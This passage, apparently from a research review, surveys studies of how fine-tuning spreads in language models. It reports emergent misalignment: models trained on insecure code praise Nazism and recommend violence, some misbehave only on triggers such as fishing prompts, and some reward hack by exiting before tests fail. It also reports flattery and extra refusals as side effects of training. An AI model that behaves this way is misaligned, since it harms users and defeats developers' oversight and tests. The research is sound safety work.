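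Another possible explanation is that the Dolly examples simply made the model worse. The dataset has known quality problems, and the model trained on it scored 22% on the test's control questions, compared with 56% before fine-tuning and 78% after training on the coding examples. The study also didn't test any other kind of training, such as mathematics, so its results don't show whether coding is unusually safe or helpfulness training is unusually damaging.

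The reinforcement learning runs used different helpfulness data and produced a result in the same direction, but they also used a different reward model for each subject. Both runs lowered the score substantially, so coding is not harmless in every form of training. All the models were trained on the compassion texts, so the scores don't measure how much compassion came from those texts.

A second test, of general moral reasoning, is harder to interpret because the coding model led by 25.5 points in one run of the English questions but by only 2.8 in another. The result on animals is more consistent and held across languages, although the fine-tuning data were all in English. It seems reasonable to treat the study as a warning that ordinary post-training can erode a value the training data never mention, but not yet as a guide to which data are safe.

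### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Documents readily change what a model knows and says about itself. Google DeepMind found that midtraining taught Gemini to state its intended traits much better than chat examples did. But its early midtrained models could recall the traits well before they reliably showed them in conversation. In the finished versions, chat examples improved scores on all four alignment tests, while midtraining improved scores on most of them. Similarly, documents influenced OpenAI's models when the questions resembled the documents, and Baines and colleagues' dispatcher could recite a charter that it no longer followed. Studies that test stated views or familiar scenarios will therefore tend to report a larger effect from documents than studies that test actions in new situations.

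The later training also differed. The dispatching examples left the choice between two rules open, and the documents determined that choice until a few examples favoured the other rule. Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly covered other subjects, so it gave little evidence about the choices in their test. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as its documents. These results fit the formula for an ideal learner fairly well, but the formula does not explain the fall in undemonstrated Python 4 rules or in compassion, since the later examples there did not contradict the documents. Those cases look more like interference between old and new learning.

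The model's beliefs before it sees the documents may also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. Afterwards the model defended this view, even in debates and under hostile instructions.

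They then rewarded the model for hacking a set of coding problems. It became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. This suggests that the model still connected hacking with bad character, since otherwise learning to hack should have done little other damage. Putting a similar message in the prompt during the reward-hacking training, a method called inoculation prompting, did prevent the wider misalignment.

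Documents could still change what the same training taught. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which reward hackers favoured consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. The original model did not strongly associate reward hacking with consequentialism, and learning to hack did not make it more consequentialist. When the model was trained on the documents first, learning to hack did have that effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one.

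This fits the dispatching experiment, where the world was invented and pretraining had taught the model little about it. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's stories and constitution documents changed how its models behaved in scenarios that pretraining had apparently prepared them to handle badly. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of coding problems, and they note that more documents, or documents about the specific hacks, might have worked. Their documents also raised misalignment on one test before any reward hacking, so the documents may have strengthened the association they were meant to weaken.

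Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are the hardest to reconcile, since both companies used capable models and followed the documents with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and its reasons at length, while OpenAI's were short scenarios about many different AIs. Anthropic then rewarded harmlessness, and OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. Either difference could explain why the effect lasted in one case and faded in the other. Training models on each set of documents, followed by each kind of reinforcement learning, would help separate the two explanations, but neither company has reported this experiment.

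## Why narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident in early 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to praise Nazi ideology and recommend violence. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and the research that followed.

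The training set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, none of which mentioned security. Each answer was code with a security hole and no comment or warning. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

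The fine-tuned model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it had not simply become more obedient. Models that the team fine-tuned to comply with such requests did so, but unlike the first model, they rarely volunteered anything malicious.

### The same code for a security course

The most informative control kept the insecure answers and changed only the requests. The user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on these examples showed no comparable misalignment on the eight questions, and neither did models trained on secure code.

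The content of the answers alone therefore cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples also matters. A programmer who adds a security hole to someone's code without mentioning it is probably malicious or careless, while one who gives the same code to a teacher is being helpful.

By Bayes' rule, an ideal learner would treat insecure code as strong evidence of a malicious assistant only when the user hadn't asked for it. Suppose a malicious assistant would answer an ordinary coding request with insecure code 90% of the time, and a helpful one 5% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 18. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants would supply it about equally often, so the odds hardly change.

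*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that training on the course examples, the control, can also cause some misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers when asked the eight questions normally, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when each question was surrounded by text about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings. GPT-4o trained on the course examples gave only 0.3% misaligned answers even with the added text. A harmless reason for the request thus removes most of the effect, but GPT-4.1 kept some misalignment that the usual test did not detect.

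Emergent misalignment can also occur when a person would see no bad intent in the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on answers that expressed odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers, then removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. A reader would find no malice in those sequences, so emergent misalignment does not always depend on implied intent, at least in the ordinary sense.

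### Competing explanations

A narrow rule and a broad one both fit the insecure-code examples, and researchers disagree about why models so often learn the broad one. The main explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A generally bad character is easier to learn than one bad habit | Harmful answers on many subjects, including in models that never had safety training |
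| Fine-tuning erases earlier safety training | Similar damage from harmless fine-tuning, and little change in models with no safety training to lose |
| Bad behaviour spreads to prompts that share features with the training examples | More harm on similar prompts and less on distant ones |

A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well has to keep two kinds of conduct separate, which may be more complicated than behaving badly everywhere. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. This would be a case of simplicity bias. Pretraining probably contributes too, because fiction and the web contain many characters who are bad in general and few who behave badly only when programming.

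*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety alignment. That cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on secure code did not cause similar damage. Betley and colleagues also found the effect when they fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had no earlier post-training, and at a higher rate than in the post-trained version. This comparison is a little imprecise because the pretrained model answered everything with code. The team had to place each question inside a small web program, and some answers, such as a line of code that displayed the message "join my cult", were hard to classify.

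Forgetting an old rule and overextending a new one can also look alike. In a 2025 post on selective generalisation, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues taught a small model to name one of three colours for each combination of a point and a trigger word. They then changed the correct colours for one category of words, positive emotions, and trained the model on that category alone. Its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. They call this catastrophic forgetting, but a model that had only forgotten the old rule should still guess correctly some of the time, so this one may have applied the new colours everywhere.

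The strongest evidence for shared features comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts closer to that average produced more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that worked best in each model.

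Changing the format of the examples also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as programming advice, keeping the content the same. The advice format led to more misalignment than the code format, by an average of 52.5%. This may be because the test questions also ask for advice or opinions.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. As further evidence, they told four original models to act evil and found no consistent link between distance and harm. The average correlation was −0.08, but individual results ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. A persona acquired through training might also vary in strength between settings, whereas a prompt switches one on for the whole conversation.

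Another of their results is harder to explain by a single bad character. If every kind of bad data strengthened the same character, removing the internal change that one dataset caused should also help a model trained on another. In a version of Olmo 3.1 trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction of activity associated with its own misalignment reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%.

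Dubiński and colleagues show that broad misalignment can depend on specific conditions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a prompt described the user as bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. These answers went beyond poisonous recipes, so the model had learned something broader than its examples, but it showed this only when the prompt was related to the sea.

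Ordinary examples can create the same kind of boundary. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they instructed the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The chats were counterexamples to "behave badly everywhere", like the CoinRun levels with the coin in a different place, but they were consistent with "behave badly when the prompt looks like programming".

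On this evidence, the explanations based on character and shared features are probably both partly right. The examples can teach behaviour much broader than the task, and how closely a new prompt resembles those examples affects how often that behaviour appears. Similarity doesn't explain all of the variation, though. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the ends of the eight questions, which hardly changes their meaning, the harm scores varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, and distance from the training examples did not predict those changes.

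### Predicting how far it spreads

If bad behaviour spreads in a regular way, developers could estimate the damage outside the training subject from the damage inside it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on five models with seven to 14 billion weights. They trained the models to give unsafe advice on one subject, or to flatter the user, and measured the same behaviour on other subjects. They varied the learning rate, the number of examples, the length of training and other settings. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to the line

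$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate on the other one. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope $\beta$ shows how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it.

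For example, suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe advice on the other subject 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the rate on the other subject would rise to 54%, and at a medical rate of 98% it would reach 76%.

A single line fitted all five models well for each of 14 pairs of subjects, explaining at least 90% of the variation. It predicted models left out of the fit less well, explaining a median of 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. For the spread from extreme sports to medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Wen and colleagues found that emergent misalignment varies between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, which is another reason not to expect an exact law.

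Adjusting most of the usual training settings moved models along the line without changing it much. For example, a lower learning rate reduced the spread mainly because the model also learned less on the training subject. Changing which layers were trained had more effect. In all ten pairs of subjects, the slope for unsafe advice was lower when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. But flattery appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject, regardless of which layers were trained.

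In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how training a model on one value affects its other values. They trained separate copies of four open models, each on one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They put each copy in situations where two values conflicted and measured how far it had moved towards or away from the values it wasn't trained on. If a model's score for a value rose from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, the effect was 0.5, because training had closed half of the remaining gap to 1.

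The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how strongly training on one value affected the other, with a correlation of just 0.05. Liu and colleagues got a correlation of 0.45 by comparing the models' internal activity on answers that supported or opposed each value. This is still far below 0.89, their estimate of the best that any symmetric measure of similarity could do. A developer could use this comparison to decide which side effects to test for, but not to rule any out.

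The lines in Mukherjee and colleagues' study also depend on a good measure of bad behaviour. Most studies of emergent misalignment measure it as a single rate on a few questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that separates eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery, discrimination, dangerous content and hostility to humans. It has 3,202 test items and excludes those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. It also tracks general ability and refusals, because a damaged model can give harmful answers by mistake.

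The team applied EMERGE to eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, with one training run for each combination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had become worse. These differences are another reason to doubt that all bad data produce the same bad character. They also mean a developer could reduce the overall rate and miss an increase in a particular behaviour such as deception. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers changed very little, so the prompts alone did not cause the misalignment.

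Small details of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Much of this apparent effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

### Rewarding good behaviour

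Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this. The team wrote realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and nine other areas, in which a good answer required traits such as truthfulness, fairness or caution about irreversible harm. These conversations replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing.

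The model trained on the beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and good conduct, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

A version whose special conversations were all about health gives better evidence that improvements spread. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score on questions like those Betley and colleagues used rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, which could be due to chance. Health is a single subject, but truthfulness is not a narrow skill, and several of the other tests also measured honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and consider it part of their hypothesis that a few general traits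 underlie many kinds of good conduct.

They also ran a control, resembling the security-course experiment in reverse, that kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. The model trained this way did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, while the original improved on seven. Exposure to ethical situations was therefore not enough, and the reward had to distinguish good conduct from mere compliance. This may be one reason the effects were broader than those of the documents about well-behaved AIs in OpenAI's earlier study.

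As a side effect, the model refused more requests than the comparison model: 2.7% against 1.5% for everyday requests, and 23.9% against 13.2% on the safety tests. The extra refusals don't account for the whole improvement, since the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions that both models had answered. Whether the extra caution is an improvement depends on the user. When someone with itchy eyes every spring asked for a definite diagnosis, the comparison model said hay fever, while the more cautious model said that hay fever was likely but that it couldn't be certain online.

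Beneficial training may also protect a model against later bad examples. OpenAI fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one with beneficial training and one without. Scores on the questions about general misalignment fell by 0.08 for the first model and 0.36 for the second. But the second model had not been through any of the reinforcement learning, so the protection could have come from reinforcement learning in general.

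Training a model to have a good trait can have bad side effects. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

The security-course control suggests a remedy. If a request for insecure code makes the insecure answer less revealing, developers can add such a request to their training data. This method, called inoculation prompting, prevented wider misalignment in Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking experiment. Tan and colleagues put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example, fine-tune the model as usual, and leave the instruction out when they use the model.

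The first tests used harmless traits. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters normally taught it both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction was added to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

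Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking, or odd tastes in music and art. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples.

A likely reason is that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. Training pushes up the probability $p$ of each token in an example with a force proportional to $1-p$. If the instruction raises the probability of a malicious token from 1% to 90%, the force falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so the weights change much less. The model also ties what it does learn to the instruction, which is absent in normal use.

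Several results support this account. An instruction with similar wording that did not mention the flaw in the code gave no protection. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. An equivalent instruction for Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, compared many instructions in four other settings, including code that cheats on its tests and toxic replies on Reddit. Instructions that made the original model misbehave more usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In one exception, none of the instructions made a pretrained Qwen model cheat before fine-tuning, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. Wording also mattered in ways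 that are hard to anticipate. For example, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective against flattery.

Inoculation can make a behaviour depend on the prompt instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary questions and answers mixed with 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, all in a distinctive format. When they asked for the model's name in that format, it said Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten inoculated models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers. But when the test included the instruction, those seven gave the name almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought it back.

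The leftover misalignment is smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained models with an instruction that asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the instruction at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment that similar or opposite instructions triggered, but did not reliably help Qwen3-32B.

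Developers already use inoculation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe it in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that the method only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that part of the benefit comes from having any fixed instruction in training. But Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones, so the content matters too. To use the method, developers have to know which trait to ask for, and they may not be able to tell from data that looks harmless.

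### Keeping the lesson narrow

Another approach is to supply a few examples of good behaviour and prevent the model from changing much on them. Azarbal and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of good answers to other questions. The aim was a model that gave bad advice only on medicine, as a convenient stand-in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere.

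In their other, more realistic experiment, they trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The user was always right, so "check the answer" and "agree with the user" fitted the data equally well. The model became better at arithmetic, including a related operation that wasn't in the examples, but it also became more likely to agree with wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine.

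Simply mixing the good examples into the training data did not prevent the unwanted spread. The model learned to behave well on those examples but not in general. Making the examples count enough in training to prevent the spread made the model worse at the intended task. Azarbal and colleagues also tried limiting changes to the model's internal activity, removing the parts of each update to the model's weights that would affect its behaviour on the good examples, and training on preferences between answers. Two further methods restricted which combinations of weights could change.

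A fairly simple penalty gave the best results. It increases the training loss when the fine-tuned model's output probabilities on the prompts in the good examples differ from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The model can then change freely on medical questions but has to stay close to its old behaviour on the other prompts. Longer training with this penalty gave a better balance between learning the task and avoiding the side effects, but every method still involved some trade-off. The results for flattery varied widely between runs, so the ranking there is less certain.

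Dubiński and colleagues had much more success with mixing in good examples, at least on ordinary questions. Their mixtures contained more of these examples, and insecure code looks very different from a normal chat, so a model can probably confine the bad behaviour to code more easily. A request for medical advice resembles many other requests, so a few hundred good answers may not be enough to teach a model to confine the bad behaviour to medical advice.

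The choice of good examples mattered in both of Azarbal and colleagues' experiments. A more varied set of safety examples protected the Qwen model better than the standard set. In the arithmetic experiment, examples in which the model corrected a wrong divisor stopped it from agreeing with wrong divisors, but corrections about other subjects did not. A developer who doesn't know where the unwanted behaviour will appear therefore has trouble choosing examples that would prevent it.

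## What the inside of models shows

A model's answers show which rule it follows, but only for the questions someone thought to ask, so researchers also look inside the model. Each layer turns every token of the text into a long list of numbers. Together, these numbers are the model's activity. Researchers can record this activity and look for patterns that match some property of the input, as Park did when reading the positions of cities from a small transformer. A pattern can be present without affecting the answers, so researchers test whether it matters by switching off parts of the model or changing its activity and checking whether the answers change.

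### Two rules in one network

In the grammar experiments, some networks formed questions with the linear rule (move the first auxiliary), some with the hierarchical rule (move the main clause's auxiliary), and some kept switching between the two. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) looked for both rules inside a single network by *pruning*, which switches off parts of a trained network and leaves the rest unchanged.

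Their transformer had six layers, each with eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. The researchers put a gate on each of the 48 heads, froze the network's weights and trained only the gates, with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. By the end, each gate was either fully open or fully closed, and the heads with open gates formed a smaller subnetwork.

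They ran this search with three aims on a network that had trained for 15,000 of its 300,000 steps. The table shows how often the network chose the auxiliary that the hierarchical rule requires, on sentences where the two rules disagree.

| Aim of the search | Hierarchical choices (%) |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 30 |
| Fit the ambiguous training examples | 23 |
| Fit 100 examples that require the hierarchical rule | 100 |
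| Fit the training examples but fail on those 100 | 0 |

The last subnetwork still answered every familiar example correctly, so it was following the linear rule. The full network therefore contained parts that could carry out each rule, although it followed neither consistently.

With 48 gates there are about 280 trillion possible subnetworks, so a search might construct a rule instead of finding one already there. Ahuja and colleagues ran the same searches on networks with random weights, and every search failed. This makes it unlikely that pruning alone created the rules, though it doesn't show that the full network uses each subnetwork as a unit.

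The linear subnetwork became detectable after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000. At that point, the full network still gave the hierarchical answer only 5% of the time. Both subnetworks remained detectable for most of the rest of training, as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. A network that has started to give the right answers may therefore still contain the wrong rule.

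The training data determined whether both rules formed. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, the network generalised perfectly, and they could no longer find a linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 combinations of search settings. When the added examples fitted only the linear rule, they could not find a hierarchical subnetwork. Examples that fit only one rule thus seem to prevent the other from forming, at least when they are present from the start and make up about 9% of the data. The experiment did not test whether adding them later would remove a rule that had already formed.

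This picture of competing subnetworks resembles Wen and colleagues' explanation for the sudden jumps between neighbouring Olmo 3 checkpoints, but it may not fit large pretrained models. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) pruned a pretrained language model with different random seeds and found subnetworks that did equally well on familiar data but generalised differently. These subnetworks all shared a set of attention heads that compute shallow features, so they were not separate solutions. The full model generalised by adding heads that interact with this shared core. If that is typical, an engineer could not simply remove the shortcut and keep the good rule, because the good rule would depend on some of the same parts.

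Even in the small transformers, the searches generally found neither subnetwork when there was only one attention head per layer. Yet these networks generalised somewhat better than networks with four heads per layer.

### Removing and adding a persona

Another method changes a model's activity instead of its parts. Researchers treat the list of numbers at a layer as a point $h$ in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which some properties correspond to directions. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, they can remove it from the activity or add it with strength $c$:

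$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (h \cdot v)\,v, \qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + c\,v$$

Removal sets the activity along $v$ to zero and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The same operations work for a *subspace*, a group of several directions.

Nadaf (2026) used these operations in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* to test whether emergent misalignment depends on something in the model before it is given any bad examples. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had already been through ordinary post-training. Nadaf ran the same answers through it twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity came from the descriptions.

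For each of four subjects, including code and extreme sports, Nadaf kept the four directions, in a space of 5,120 dimensions, that captured most of this difference. The four resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The model therefore represented a reckless programmer and a reckless sports adviser in partly the same way. Most of the shared part lay outside the directions Nadaf found for writing style.

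Nadaf saved the shared subspace before any fine-tuning and then intervened on it in several ways. The percentages measure how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions outside the fine-tuning subject.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7 |
| Subspace removed from activity throughout fine-tuning | 0.0 |
| Random subspace of the same size removed instead | 27.5 |
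| Subspace added to a model without bad fine-tuning, at five rising strengths | 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8, 45.4 |

At least 98% of the answers remained coherent over this range of strengths, and adding a random direction of the same size caused no misalignment. At higher strengths, the answers began to lose coherence.

In a further control, Nadaf left the activity alone and changed the gradients, the calculated directions in which training moves the weights. Nadaf removed the part of each gradient that lay along the subspace, so training could not push the weights in those directions. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% in the matching ordinary run. Nadaf interprets this to mean that the model uses the persona through a few directions of activity, but that fine-tuning can strengthen it through weight changes in other directions. The two experiments are not perfectly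 comparable, because the gradient runs trained only two types of weight matrix instead of seven.

These results are good evidence that the subspace contributes to emergent misalignment in this model, since removing it and adding it had opposite effects. It is less clear what the subspace represents. Removing it during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training examples, and its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to play a bad adviser at all, not just its tendency to extend bad advice from one subject to others. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

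Models can also give misaligned answers without the subspace. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers, misalignment fell by only about 36%. Several attempts to edit the subspace out of the finished weights left the tendency in place. Steering a model away from the persona during fine-tuning may even increase misalignment. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a smaller model, in which this raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

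Nadaf's study gives only weak support to the idea that a model infers a bad persona from the intent behind its examples. Nadaf compared the first weight update from insecure code with the first from the same code written for a security course. The insecure version moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers, but an update from harmless chats moved it further than either. After 375 steps, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned in the insecure-code models, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% in the security-course models. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite for GPT-4o. So the persona was available from the start, but something other than implied intent seems to account for most of the early movement towards it.

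Nadaf extracted the subspace from a post-trained model, so it could have come from either pretraining or post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for pretraining. In OLMo-3-7B, directions for traits such as evil and flattery appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant still changed its behaviour, although the directions kept shifting during the rest of pretraining. The study used a different model and method from Nadaf's, so it makes an early origin for Nadaf's subspace plausible but doesn't prove it.

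### What earlier activity predicts

If a model's existing representation shapes what fine-tuning teaches, its activity before fine-tuning should help predict its behaviour afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activity on hundreds of test questions and measured how strongly it pointed in each of 150 directions. They then fitted a simple formula to predict from these measurements how harmful the answers to each question would be after fine-tuning.

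The formula explained between 20% and 50% of the variance in scores on questions it had not been fitted to. It worked with activity from either the original assistant or the version that had only been pretrained. Part of this success may reflect each question's subject, since a question about drugs gives a model more opportunity to do harm than one about grammar. Still, much of the variation between questions was predictable before the model saw any bad examples. The remaining half or more presumably depends on the fine-tuning data, chance and details that the formula missed.

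Zhang and colleagues also examined how activity changed during fine-tuning. Test questions whose activity overlapped more with that of the training prompts before fine-tuning tended to shift in a more similar way. At one middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. The result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour is more common on prompts close to the training examples. It suggests that this happens because fine-tuning changes the representations of related prompts in similar ways, whether or not the developer wanted them all to change.

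Next, the researchers asked whether ordinary training could reach a solution that fits the bad examples equally well but does less damage elsewhere. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice many times, with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or repeatedly rose and fell. They searched for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also behaved better on other subjects. On their largest sets of questions, the biggest such advantage was between 1.5 and 4 points out of 100. Larger gaps on small sets were probably noise.

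None of these learning-rate schedules led to a clearly better solution, which fits Soligo and colleagues' argument that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. A better solution may still exist. A different schedule changes the path through the possible weights but not the goal of training, while the penalty that Azarbal and colleagues used to limit side effects did change the goal.

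### Tracing an answer to its training examples

The methods so far show what a model contains but not which examples put it there. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results. Nobody can do that for each of billions of documents, so researchers use *influence functions*, a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. The estimated effect of a training example $z$ on some measure $f$ of a model's behaviour is

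$$I_f(z) = -\,\nabla f \cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

The training gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ describes how the loss on the example changes with each weight, and the test gradient $\nabla f$ describes how the behaviour changes with each weight. The formula places the inverse of the curvature $H$ between them. The curvature measures how sharply the total training loss rises when the weights move. If it is high in some direction, moving the weights that way would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, so one more example can't move them far. An example has a large influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour and has fairly low curvature.

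For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$, which is also its prediction for every example, and its loss is half the squared error. After training on ten numbers with an average of 5, $w$ is 5 and the curvature is 1. Now add the number 16 to the data and ask how the loss on a test example of 8 will change. The training gradient is 5 − 16 = −11 and the test gradient is 5 − 8 = −3, so the influence is −(−3) × 1 × (−11) = −33. Since the original data has ten examples, we multiply this by 1/10 to get a predicted change of −3.3. Retraining with the new number moves $w$ to 6 and lowers the test loss from 4.5 to 2, a change of −2.5. The formula gets the direction right but overstates the size, because it extends a straight line from the starting point.

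For a language model, $H$ has a row and a column for every weight. With 52 billion weights, that would be more than $10^{21}$ numbers. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation possible at this size with a series of approximations:

- They replaced $H$ with a simpler measure of curvature and added a small constant to it, because the true inverse may not exist for a network with many equally good solutions.
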